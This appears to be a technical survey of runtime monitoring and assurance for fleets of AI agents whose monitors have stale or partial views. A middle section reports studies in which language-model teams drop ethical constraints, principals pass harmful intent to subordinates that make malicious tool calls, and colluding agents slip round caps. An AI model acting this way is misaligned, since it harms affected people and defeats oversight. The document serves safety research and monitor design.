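# Runtime safety for fleets of AI agents whose monitors see stale or partial information

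## Agents, monitors and runtime assurance

Runtime safety is the practice of keeping a system from doing harm while it runs, rather than proving beforehand that it can do no harm. It is needed for systems too complicated to prove much about, such as a neural network that flies a drone or a language model that edits a company's files. An agent is a robot or program that takes in information, chooses actions and carries them out. A fleet is several agents that act at the same time in a shared environment, such as warehouse robots on one floor or software agents that spend from one account. A monitor is a process that watches a running system and reports whether a stated property holds; this report is called a verdict.

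A local property concerns a single agent. For example, a monitor can check that a robot stays under two metres per second by reading that robot's speedometer. A group property concerns how agents relate to each other. An example is that no two robots come within a metre of each other, which a monitor cannot check from even a complete record of one robot. For group properties, the practical question is what information a monitor needs, and how soon, to catch a violation in time to stop it.

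### Traces, states and views

Monitors work from records of events. *Runtime Verification for Decentralised and Distributed Systems* (Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez) defines a local trace as a totally ordered log of events at one location. The order matters because many rules specify which events must come before others. An execution trace of the whole fleet combines the local traces. Combining them is easy if all the agents share a clock. *Organising LTL Monitors over Distributed Systems with a Global Clock* (Colombo and Falcone) takes the union of the events that the components recorded at each tick.

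The global state is the condition of every agent and of their shared environment at one instant, including any messages still in transit. No monitor can observe it directly, because reports take time to travel, and by the time the last one arrives the first may be out of date. Francalanza and colleagues note that in some systems it is impossible, even in theory, to build and maintain a global view. *Distributed Snapshots*, by Chandy and Lamport, gives an algorithm by which one process can determine a global state while the computation continues. It helps most with what they call stable properties, which, like deadlock, stay true once they become true. It helps less when two robots pass too close to each other, because a second later they are apart again.

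The part of the fleet's behaviour that a monitor does receive is its view.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide properties into two classes. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution $\sigma$ as an infinite sequence of states and a property $P$ as a set of such sequences. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every execution $\sigma$,

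$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \ge 0 \;\; \forall \beta: \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P.$$

Whenever an execution violates a safety property, there is a definite point after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair it. For example, nothing that happens after a collision can undo it. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, since a request that has gone unanswered for a week could still be answered tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

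The distinction matters to monitors because a monitor only ever has the beginning of a run, a point that Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*, count among the basic limits of the field. A finite beginning can prove that a safety property has failed. It can never prove that a liveness property has. The usual remedy is a deadline: "every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, and a monitor can catch the violation at the eleventh second. (A finite beginning often proves nothing either way, which is why many monitoring languages have a third verdict, unknown.)

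The definition guarantees that a violation eventually becomes recognisable to an observer who sees the full sequence of global states, but a fleet monitor with a narrower view may never be able to recognise it.

### Reporting and intervening

Runtime verification checks a running system's behaviour against a formal specification and gives a verdict. Runtime assurance also overrides the system when it is about to become unsafe. The literature often confuses the two terms. Brat and Pai (2023) distinguish them in roughly this way in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of NASA recommendations for civil aviation, but they also count a warning alarm as a form of assurance.

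*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts an incident over Arizona in May 2016 that shows why the difference matters. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit. As the aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, the instructor, flying nearby, ordered the student by radio to recover. The warning and the orders were correct, but the student was unconscious and could not act on them. At about the time of the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

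### One robot and a wall

The best-known design for this kind of intervention is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) credits the idea to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Simplex has three parts. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a human, does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The baseline controller is simple and trusted, but usually worse at the job. The decision module passes the main controller's commands through as long as that is safe and otherwise hands control to the baseline controller.

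Suppose a robot is $d$ metres from a wall and driving straight at it at $v$ metres per second. It can speed up or brake by at most 1 metre per second every second. The safety property is that $d$ never falls below zero, and the baseline controller brakes as hard as it can.

Suppose the robot is 8 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 5 metres per second. It has hit nothing, so it still satisfies the safety property. But braking from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2$, here 12.5 metres, so it will hit the wall whatever any controller does. A decision module that waited until the property was violated, or nearly violated, would switch too late for the baseline controller to prevent the collision.

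So Simplex needs two sets of states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints now, and recoverable if the baseline controller, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states for ever. For the robot, the admissible states are those with $d \ge 0$. The recoverable ones are those with

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad v \le \sqrt{2d}.$$

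At 8 metres the highest safe speed is therefore 4 metres per second.

Hobbs and colleagues give a switching rule in which the decision module computes, at every control step, where the proposed command would put the robot one step later. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through. If not, the baseline controller acts instead.

The robot is 8.5 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 4 metres per second, with a control step of a tenth of a second. It needs 8 metres to stop, which leaves half a metre to spare. If the main controller proposes coasting, the decision module accepts, because after one step the robot would be 8.1 metres away and still need 8 metres to stop. If the main controller proposes full acceleration, the decision module rejects it and brakes, because after one step the robot would be about 8.10 metres away at 4.1 metres per second and need about 8.41 metres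 to stop. Braking also leaves the robot in a recoverable state, with the same half metre to spare.

The argument that the robot always stays in a recoverable state is by induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state. The decision module accepts a command only after checking that it leads to another recoverable state. If it rejects the command, the baseline controller acts instead, which by the definition of a recoverable state also leads to a recoverable state. The argument holds whatever the main controller is and however badly it behaves, which makes the design attractive for systems that contain machine learning. However, it requires an accurate model of the robot, and the decision module must have the robot's true current state.

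A common variant skips the prediction and switches when the current state comes within some margin of the edge of the recoverable set. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* bases the margin on the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of one time step, so a longer step needs a larger margin. For the robot at 4 metres per second, full acceleration reduces the spare distance at about 8 metres per second, so a step of 0.1 seconds requires a margin of about 0.8 metres.

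The recoverable set is easy to find for a point and a wall but hard to find for most real machines. Engineers can compute it in advance, but the methods scale badly and tend to give a set much smaller than it could be. Alternatively, the decision module can simulate the baseline controller at every step and accept a command only if the simulated path stays admissible and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at rest. This works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, though the prediction gets less reliable the further ahead it runs. The problem is still open, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats describing this set as what limits safe switching.

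Switching back to the main controller as soon as the danger passes may make the robot flip between full throttle and full brakes. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module waits until the trusted controller has stabilised the system before switching back.

What the baseline controller should do depends on the machine. Braking suits a wheeled robot, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its safe fallback may be to fly in circles. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can itself be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. Brat and Pai recommend that developers verify that the fallback is safe from any viable state in which the monitor might invoke it.

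A larger safety margin may also leave an aircraft with no protection, because pilots may switch off a system that intervenes unnecessarily. The designers of Auto GCAS had test pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests, they derived the limit that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before a recovery would scrape the terrain. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

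### Where the monitors sit

The wall does not move, and the robot measures its own speed. If a second robot takes the wall's place, some of the state that the decision module needs is on another machine. Dividing the switch among many agents is a separate problem, but even a monitor that only reports needs a way to get its information. There are three basic arrangements for this.

A central monitor receives events from every agent. For example, if three software agents may together spend $100 a day, each one reports every purchase and the monitor adds them up. Falcone (2018), in *Monitoring Decentralized Specifications*, reports that the delay before a verdict stays constant as the fleet grows, while the number of messages rises in proportion to the number of components. This assumes that the network keeps up. *Distributed system contract monitoring* describes the arrangement as appealing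 for its simplicity but criticizes the extra traffic and the needless exposure of data, which may have to cross untrusted networks.

The second arrangement gives each agent its own monitor, which reads that agent's trace directly. This is enough to check local properties, but the monitors must communicate to check the shared budget. If they do, they can match a central monitor. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and Anastasiadi, 2024) studies rules about sets of traces. From each rule it generates both a single monitor that observes every trace and a group of communicating monitors with one trace each, and it proves the two equivalent. The proof uses weak bisimulation, which ignores internal steps, so the result covers which verdict the monitors reach but does not limit how long they take to reach it.

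Colombo and Falcone's hierarchical design lies in between. It breaks a rule into parts, places each part near the agent whose events it mentions, and links the parts into a tree. Each monitor tells its parent whether its part is true, false or still undecided. Messages stay small, and a low branch can often determine the verdict without involving the rest of the tree, but the delay can grow with the tree's depth. *Distributed system contract monitoring* adds that such local monitors have to be in place before the run begins, which suits a fixed fleet better than one whose members come and go.

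How well a hierarchy of monitors works depends on how well the rule can be checked from summaries. A budget is easy to check this way because each branch can report a single total. A minimum distance between robots is harder. Two supervisors in a warehouse can each truthfully report no violations in their own half while a robot from one half gets too close to a robot from the other. Their parent would need the positions of robots near the boundary to detect this.

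### Partial and stale information

A monitor's information can be partial, stale or both. It is partial when it leaves out agents or variables, as when a purchasing agent never reports or robots send their positions but not their speeds. It is stale when it describes an earlier state. Either problem can occur without the other, since a monitor may have current reports from only half the fleet or minute-old reports from all of it.

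Staleness has a standard measure, the age of information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it at time $t$ as

$$\Delta(t) = t - u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ is the time at which the source generated the freshest report that the monitor has received so far. Suppose a robot generates report A at 0 seconds, report B at 4 seconds and report C at 6 seconds, and the network delays B so badly that it arrives last.

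| Time | Event at the monitor | $u(t)$ | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | A arrives | 0 s | 1 s |
| just before 7 s | nothing since A | 0 s | almost 7 s |
| 7 s | C arrives | 6 s | 1 s |
| 9 s | B arrives | 6 s | 3 s |

The age increases by one second every second and drops when a fresher report arrives. B's arrival doesn't change the age because the formula in *Age of Information in Random Access Networks* (2020) uses the most recently generated report among those received, which may not be the last to arrive. A monitor that overwrote C with B would replace newer information with older information.

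*Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) stresses that age differs from latency, the time a message spends in transit. Report A took one second to arrive, but its information was almost seven seconds old when C replaced it. Sending more reports does not always help. Yates and colleagues explain that a source that transmits as fast as it can may create a backlog in the network, so that each report is already old when it arrives. In that case, the monitor gets fresher information if the source sends less often.

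The tolerable age of a state report depends on what the agent can do after the state is measured. In the robot example, suppose the decision module now receives the state by radio. The report gives 8.5 metres and 4 metres per second, which is recoverable with half a metre to spare. The robot uses up that half metre in an eighth of a second if it coasts, and in about half that time if it accelerates.

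## How individually safe agents produce an unsafe group

A monitor that watches only one robot can catch it breaking its own rules, such as by driving into a wall. But a fleet can fail even when no agent breaks a rule. Suppose ten purchasing agents share a budget of $100 a day, and each has a personal cap of $15. If each agent spends $12 one day, they all stay within their caps but together exceed the shared budget by $20.

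To state this exactly, write $\sigma_i$ for the behaviour of agent $i$, $L_i$ for the set of behaviours that its local property allows, and $G$ for the set of joint behaviours that the group property allows. A group failure occurs when

$$\sigma_i \in L_i \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{but} \quad (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n) \notin G.$$

Whether the failure appears only at the group level depends on the local rules chosen. If each agent's cap had been 10, the same purchases would have been ten local violations, and ten separate monitors would have caught them.

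### Six kinds of group failure

The purchasing agents break a limit on a sum. Agents can break a limit on a count in the same way. If a lift can carry four robots and five robots each have permission to ride, all five can roll in together. A group can also break a minimum count. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a database that must always contain at least one user. If it has two users and two programs each delete a different one at the same moment, no users remain, although either deletion alone would have left one.

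Agents that each reveal little can together leak private information. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) splits private facts among several agents. One agent has a table linking ID numbers to names, and another has a table linking the same numbers to products. Neither table reveals much, but anyone who questions both agents can connect a named person to a product. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers agents that work in sequence, and limits how much each agent's output may reveal about that agent's own secret. The whole sequence can still leak much more than any of these limits suggests, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced.

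Agents can act in the wrong order. One agent copies a database to a new server and another deletes the original. Each agent's log looks correct by itself, but if the deletion comes first, the data are lost.

Agents can also block each other. The standard illustration is the dining philosophers: five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat, although every move was legal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, set language models this problem. When all five agents moved at the same time, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13% for agents that moved at random. (The figures include runs in which the agents mostly waited until time ran out.)

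In a feedback cascade, each agent's reasonable response makes the other respond more strongly. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a Gradient Institute report on fleets that one organisation controls, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary retailer with two agents. One must keep products in stock, and the other must keep cash from sitting in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, so the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for orders above 10,000 dollars. The stock agent responds by splitting its orders into lots of 9,999 dollars. Both agents meet their own targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortage and surplus.

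### When local rules are enough

Lowering the ten caps from 15 to 10 makes the budget safe. The fleet can then spend at most 100, whatever each agent does and however little it knows about the others. In general, local rules guarantee a group property exactly when every combination of permitted behaviours is acceptable:

$$L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_n \subseteq G.$$

For a budget $B$ and caps $c_1, \dots, c_n$, this means $c_1 + \cdots + c_n \le B$.

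The guarantee leaves part of the budget unused when some agents are idle. On a day when only three agents have work, they can spend at most 30 between them, so at least 70 stays unused even if they need it. With equal caps and $k$ of the $n$ agents active, the unused amount is at least $B(1 - k/n)$.

No fixed set of caps can remove this waste without letting the group overspend. Agent 1 could safely spend all 100 if the others spent nothing, and so could agent 2, but caps that allowed both would also allow the two agents to spend 200 together. To permit all safe spending, each agent's limit has to depend on what the others are doing, which requires information that may arrive late.

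Sometimes agents lose nothing when a rule forbids some of their behaviour. In one version of the philosophers' problem, Hasan and BusiReddyGari told even-numbered agents to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to reach for the left. Agents deadlock only when all of them hold the fork on the same side, so agents that follow this rule cannot deadlock. Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of runs without the instruction and in none of 20 runs with it. Three rounds of messages before each move worked equally well, but with a single round the agents still deadlocked in 87% of runs.

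### What agents can keep without coordinating

Whether agents need to communicate depends on both the rule and what the agents are doing. Bailis and colleagues worked this out for databases that keep copies of the same data on several servers, where each server changes its own copy and the servers merge their changes later. An invariant is a condition the data must always satisfy, such as "total spending is at most 100". Coordination means that operations must communicate or wait for each other before they can finish.

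Their test is called invariant confluence. Take a valid starting state and let two servers work separately, each keeping its own copy valid. Call the resulting states $D_1$ and $D_2$, and write $D_1 \sqcup D_2$ for the state that results from merging them. The operations are confluent with respect to an invariant $I$ if, for every such pair,

$$I(D_1 \sqcup D_2) = \text{true}.$$

Spending from a shared budget fails the test. Suppose two agents know the fleet has spent 90. One buys something for 8 and records a total of 98, while the other buys something for 7 and records 97. Each total is within the budget, but the merged total of 105 exceeds it.

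Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can keep an invariant true at all times, respond to every request without coordination and eventually bring its copies into agreement if and only if its operations are confluent. The "only if" rules out a cleverer protocol for the budget. Agents must wait for each other, turn down purchases that look affordable, or never reconcile their accounts. Small changes to the operation can change the answer:

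| Rule | Operation | Safe without coordination? |
|---|---|---|
| A total stays below a limit | Add to the total | No |
| A total stays below a limit | Subtract from the total | Yes |
| A total stays above a limit | Add to the total | Yes |
| A total stays above a limit | Subtract from the total | No |
| ID numbers are unique | Claim a particular number | No |
| ID numbers are unique | Take any free number | Yes |
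| Every employee belongs to an existing department | Add an employee | Yes |
| Every employee belongs to an existing department | Delete a department | No |

Servers can hand out unique numbers independently if each draws from its own block. Caps apply the same idea to money by replacing one invariant about the total with ten invariants, each about a single agent.

Designers can also use the test to determine when stale information is harmless. If the operations are confluent, an agent can check its next action against an old copy of the data and still act safely. Otherwise, even an up-to-date copy may not be enough. In the budget example, both agents had the correct total but overspent because they acted at the same moment.

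Similarly, two robots can end up less than a metre apart if each moves into a space that looks free, so they need to coordinate or stay in separate zones.

Bailis and colleagues found that many ordinary rules are confluent, including ten of the twelve invariants in TPC-C, a standard benchmark that imitates a wholesale supplier. The other two require order numbers to run in sequence. By coordinating only the assignment of those numbers, their prototype processed 12.7 million orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the earlier record. Coordinating every operation can be much slower, since message delays alone limit conflicting operations between servers in Virginia and Oregon to about twelve a second.

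### Bad agents, collusion and shared errors

Some failures hurt the whole fleet without being group failures in this sense. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The damage spreads because each agent trusts the one before it, but the fault lies with the forecasting agent alone, and a check on its forecast could have caught the error.

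Deliberate collusion is harder to separate from accidental overspending. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "collusion" for unwanted cooperation, for instance between agents that should compete in a market. Colluding agents may obey every local rule, so a monitor of the group property could see the same thing as when ten unconnected agents overspend by accident. The response should depend on the cause, because agents that overspent by accident will stay within lower caps, whereas colluding agents may look for a way round them.

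Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse and imagine five fraud detectors built on one base model, all of which miss the same new scheme. If each detector independently missed one fraud in ten, all five would miss the same fraud only once in 100,000 cases. With identical blind spots, they would all miss one in ten, so five detectors would do no better than one. The detectors make the error separately, and Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents talk each other into an error during a discussion.

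A group can fail often even when its agents rarely err and their errors are independent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests groups of up to ten agents that succeed only if every agent's final action is correct. In one set of runs with ten agents, each agent was right 96% of the time. Independent errors would give a team success rate of $0.96^{10}$, or about 67%. The observed rate was 69%, so interaction between the agents is not needed to explain it. In another set, each agent's accuracy fell from 89% in groups of two to 15% in groups of ten, and no team of six or more succeeded. Independent errors at a fixed rate cannot explain that decline, because individual agents did worse in larger groups.

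Published taxonomies mostly sort failures by cause. Hammond and colleagues start from the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, conflict is such a failure between agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation where nobody wants it. They add seven factors that make these failures more likely:

- private information
- network effects, where a small change in the connections alters the whole group
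- selection pressures in training and deployment
- feedback between agents that adapt to each other
- difficulty in making credible commitments
- goals or abilities that only the collective has
- new openings for attackers

Besides cascading errors, monoculture and conformity, Reid and colleagues list misunderstandings between agents, poor models of what other agents know, and clashes between agents' individual goals. Such lists help in deciding what to repair. A monitor has the narrower job of detecting the failure, since an overspent budget looks the same whether the cause was miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

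In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) instead sort risks by scale, from exchanges between two to five agents up to the behaviour of an entire network. They call a risk emergent if it arises from interaction, reduces safety, reliability or accountability, and cannot show up in tests of a single model. The paper includes no experiments, but researchers can test the last condition by running the same model alone and in a group.

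### Language models alone and in groups

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using twelve tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten tasks involved writing a consulting proposal and were based on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two involved building software: a news recommender that could win more views by promoting misinformation, and a system that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

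Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on the business goals but worse on ethics than the same model working alone. The single agent's consulting proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Excluding refusals, which counted as perfectly ethical, reduced the gap to 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system wrote each proposal also preferred the single agent's ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

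Transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers divided the work into narrow tasks, and ethical constraints they left out of the task descriptions tended to disappear. When an agent did raise a concern, other agents often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

The effect depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics penalty for working in a team almost vanished on the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between team and solo ethics scores for the two GPT models they tested, one of which scored low even when working alone.

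Several of the same researchers then looked for the mechanism in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared one coding agent with a team of a manager and eight coders, usually over about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. In their sepsis task, the classifier had to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases among 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, at an average cost of at most 1,000 dollars per patient. These goals conflict because treatment costs 4,000 dollars and discharge 500. Treating only 27 patients, the fewest that could meet the 95% target, would cost an average of 1,445 dollars per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

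With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's classifiers scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The drop was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the other models lost between 12 and 17. So neither a single-agent test nor a team test on another task would have predicted the team's result.

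The sepsis teams ran the assembled classifier on real data less often than single agents did. They also noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they did. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the gap on the sepsis task shrank by 84%. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

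Delegation can have opposite effects on different models. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 harmful tasks, first alone and then in pairs. Each pair normally consisted of two copies of the same model. One copy, the principal, received the task and could pass instructions to the other, the subordinate, which saw only those instructions.

| Model | Alone: complied in full | Pair: principal passed on the harmful intent | Pair: subordinate carried out its instructions in full |
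|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Ying and colleagues pressured the principals to finish, for instance with a deadline, but gave the lone agents only the task. The last column also counts instructions that the principal had rewritten, some of which may have become harmless. This matters most for GPT-5 and Gemini, which rarely passed on harmful intent. The increase for DeepSeek is more convincing, because its principals passed on harmful intent in 65% of tasks, about twice as often as the model complied alone. When the subordinates had tools in a sandbox, DeepSeek made malicious calls in 65% of tasks and Claude made none.

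In the budget example, each agent spends as it would if it were alone, but in these experiments the same model behaves differently when it works with other agents. A monitor on a subordinate agent could still catch a malicious tool call, because the call appears in that agent's own trace. The failure in the sepsis teams is harder to catch, because a coder that finishes its assigned module and never tests the whole classifier has broken no rule that applies to it.

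### Is it only a missing specification?

A sceptic could say that the purchasing agents overspent simply because their rules left out the budget, and that "emergent" is just a grander name for an incomplete specification.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) supports this view with a formal model in which capabilities can produce something new only when all the ingredients are present. If one agent has $u_1$, another has $u_2$, and the forbidden capability $f$ requires both, each agent is safe alone but the pair is unsafe. Such joint requirements occurred in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks that used several tools. Once designers have named the forbidden capabilities, there is a finite list of minimal unsafe combinations, and a group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of them. Checking whether a combination belongs on that list is a well-defined problem, though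 it can be computationally hard.

The sceptic is largely right that somebody should have written down the rules for budgets, counts, orderings and deadlocks. But a written rule can still depend on information that no single agent has. A shared budget, for example, is a clear rule, yet agents cannot keep to it without either coordinating or leaving some of the money unused.

A written goal may also fail to change what a team does. The sepsis team had its 95% target in writing from the start. Across models, sharing a safety document with every coder raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points over the ordinary team. Appointing one coder to look after the safety of the whole system, with the power to change any file, raised it by about 26 points, and doing both raised it by about 32. Making the agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

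The sceptic's position is weakest when nobody can list the dangerous combinations in advance. To prevent every privacy leak, for example, a designer would need to list every set of individually harmless answers that together reveal a secret, and that list depends on what the person asking already knows.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that the safety of a system cannot follow from the safety of its individual agents. For example, agents A1 and B1 each hold half of one dangerous recipe, and A2 and B2 each hold half of another. A1 and B2 are harmless together, and so are A2 and B1. A scheme that approves agents individually must approve all four to permit these safe pairs, but doing so also permits the dangerous pair of A1 and B1. A monitor that read every agent's context could treat the group as one large agent, but the agents may have different owners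 who do not share that access.

Bailis and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which protects only specified invariants. They advise anyone who cannot specify them all to make operations behave as if they ran one at a time. This works if every operation that starts from a correct state also ends in one. It would not stop the privacy leak, because the harmless answers reveal just as much when the agents give them one after another. Even a monitor with a complete and current view would miss the leak unless someone had specified which combinations it should look for.

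## What a partial view can and cannot detect

A monitor whose view leaves something out can fail even if the designers have written down the right rule and every report arrives without delay.

For example, two agents might share a file that they must never write to at the same time. Over 100 time slots, each agent writes in 50 and reports only that total to the monitor. If one agent wrote in slots 1 to 50 and the other in slots 51 to 100, they never collided. If both wrote in slots 1 to 50, they collided 50 times. The monitor receives the same two totals in both cases, so the totals do not show whether the agents collided.

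### Runs that look the same

Write $V(r)$ for a monitor's view of a run $r$, and let $f$ be the rule that turns views into verdicts. Suppose $r$ is safe, $r'$ is unsafe, and $V(r) = V(r')$. Then

$$f(V(r)) = f(V(r')).$$

Both runs get the same verdict, but only $r'$ contains a violation, so no rule can classify both correctly. The proof holds for any $f$, so a more capable model or a faster computer would not help. Randomizing the verdict would not help either. If a monitor reports a violation with probability $p$ on this view, it raises a false alarm on $r$ with probability $p$ and misses the violation in $r'$ with probability $1-p$, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

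Conversely, if no safe run produces the same view as an unsafe run, the monitor can avoid all errors by reporting a violation exactly when an unsafe run could have produced the view it sees.

When lookalike runs exist, the monitor needs the verdict "unknown". The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) define verdicts by what an observer knows, meaning what holds in every possible run that fits the observations. In the file example, if the agents report totals of $a$ and $b$, the number of collisions is between $\max(0, a+b-100)$ and $\min(a,b)$. With totals of 60 and 60, there must be at least 20 collisions, even though the monitor has not seen any of them. If either total is zero, there were none. If both totals are positive and add up to 100 or less, the verdict is unknown.

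Extra records can settle an unknown verdict, but they cannot reverse a definite one that the earlier records justified. Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, proves the equivalent statement about deleting records. Every possible run that fits the full records still fits after some are deleted, so if all the runs that fit the remaining records break the rule, all the runs that fit the full records break it too. The proof requires that the monitor never concludes from a missing record that nothing happened.

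Language models do not reliably follow this logic unless the prompt explains it. Han gave a model records of agent teams and asked which of the teams' rules had failed. With a generic prompt, the model gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases where the records supported none. With a prompt that explained what counts as sufficient evidence, it did so in 53 of 533 such cases, though it completed only 78% of its answers.

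A fault that is undetectable when it happens may become detectable later. Bollig calls a system diagnosable with delay $D$ if the observer always knows of a fault within $D$ steps. A system lacks this property exactly when some faulty run looks the same as a fault-free run until $D$ steps after the fault. In one of Bollig's examples, a faulty system eventually changes its signal, but it may first send the normal signal for any finite number of steps. The observer always learns of the fault, but the delay has no upper bound, so a monitor that must stop the failure cannot rely on the signal.

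### What it costs to tell the runs apart

To check the file rule, suppose the first agent sends one message to the second, which must then work out whether they ever collided. If the first agent used 50 of the 100 slots, the second may have used exactly the other 50. The agents then never collided, but they would have if the first had used any other set of 50 slots, so the first agent needs a different message for each possible set. There are $\binom{100}{50}$ such sets, about $10^{29}$, so the message needs 97 bits, compared with 100 bits for a complete list with one bit per slot.

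Computer scientists call this the disjointness problem. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) presents it as the standard example of a problem that takes a lot of communication to solve. If the agents may write in any number of the $n$ slots, a one-way message needs $n$ bits in the worst case. Even a randomised method that may be wrong a third of the time needs a number of bits proportional to $n$.

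Agents that write rarely can send fewer bits. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a method by Håstad and Wigderson for two agents that each use $k$ slots. If the agents exchange messages back and forth and accept a small chance of error, they need only on the order of $k$ bits, however many slots there are in total. *The non-adaptive query complexity of testing k-parities* (2012) shows that a single one-way message needs on the order of $k \log k$ bits when $k$ is small compared with the total number of slots.

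### Seeing only some of the events

Many violations are visible only across several events. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) studies rules for which some finite set of events is enough to prove a violation, and no further event can undo the proof. Each event in such a set is a witness event.

Suppose a violation has four witness events, one at each of four agents, and the monitor sees each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It sees all four with probability

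$$0.9^4 = 0.6561.$$

If a proof requires four witness events and a monitor receives each event independently with 90% probability, it has the full proof only 66% of the time. With ten witness events, the figure falls to 35%. To get all four events 95% of the time, the monitor would have to receive each one about 98.7% of the time.

Much of this loss occurs because the monitor misses each event independently of the others. If it instead picks 90% of jobs at random and records every event in them, it collects about the same number of records but has the full proof 90% of the time. In general, when the monitor sees each of four events with probability 0.9, its chance of seeing all four is between 60%, if it never misses more than one event per job, and 90%, if it always misses all four together.

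Larger violations can be easier to catch because the monitor can miss some of the evidence and still detect them. For example, a monitor might have an independent 90% chance of seeing each robot on a lift that holds four. If five robots board, the monitor must see all five to detect the violation, which happens 59% of the time. If six board, seeing any five is enough, and the chance rises to 89%.

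### Local verdicts and local data

To save bandwidth or protect private data, local monitors often send up verdicts instead of events. Sometimes the verdicts are enough. If the fleet's only rule is that every robot obeys its own speed limit, correct local verdicts for every robot show whether the fleet complies.

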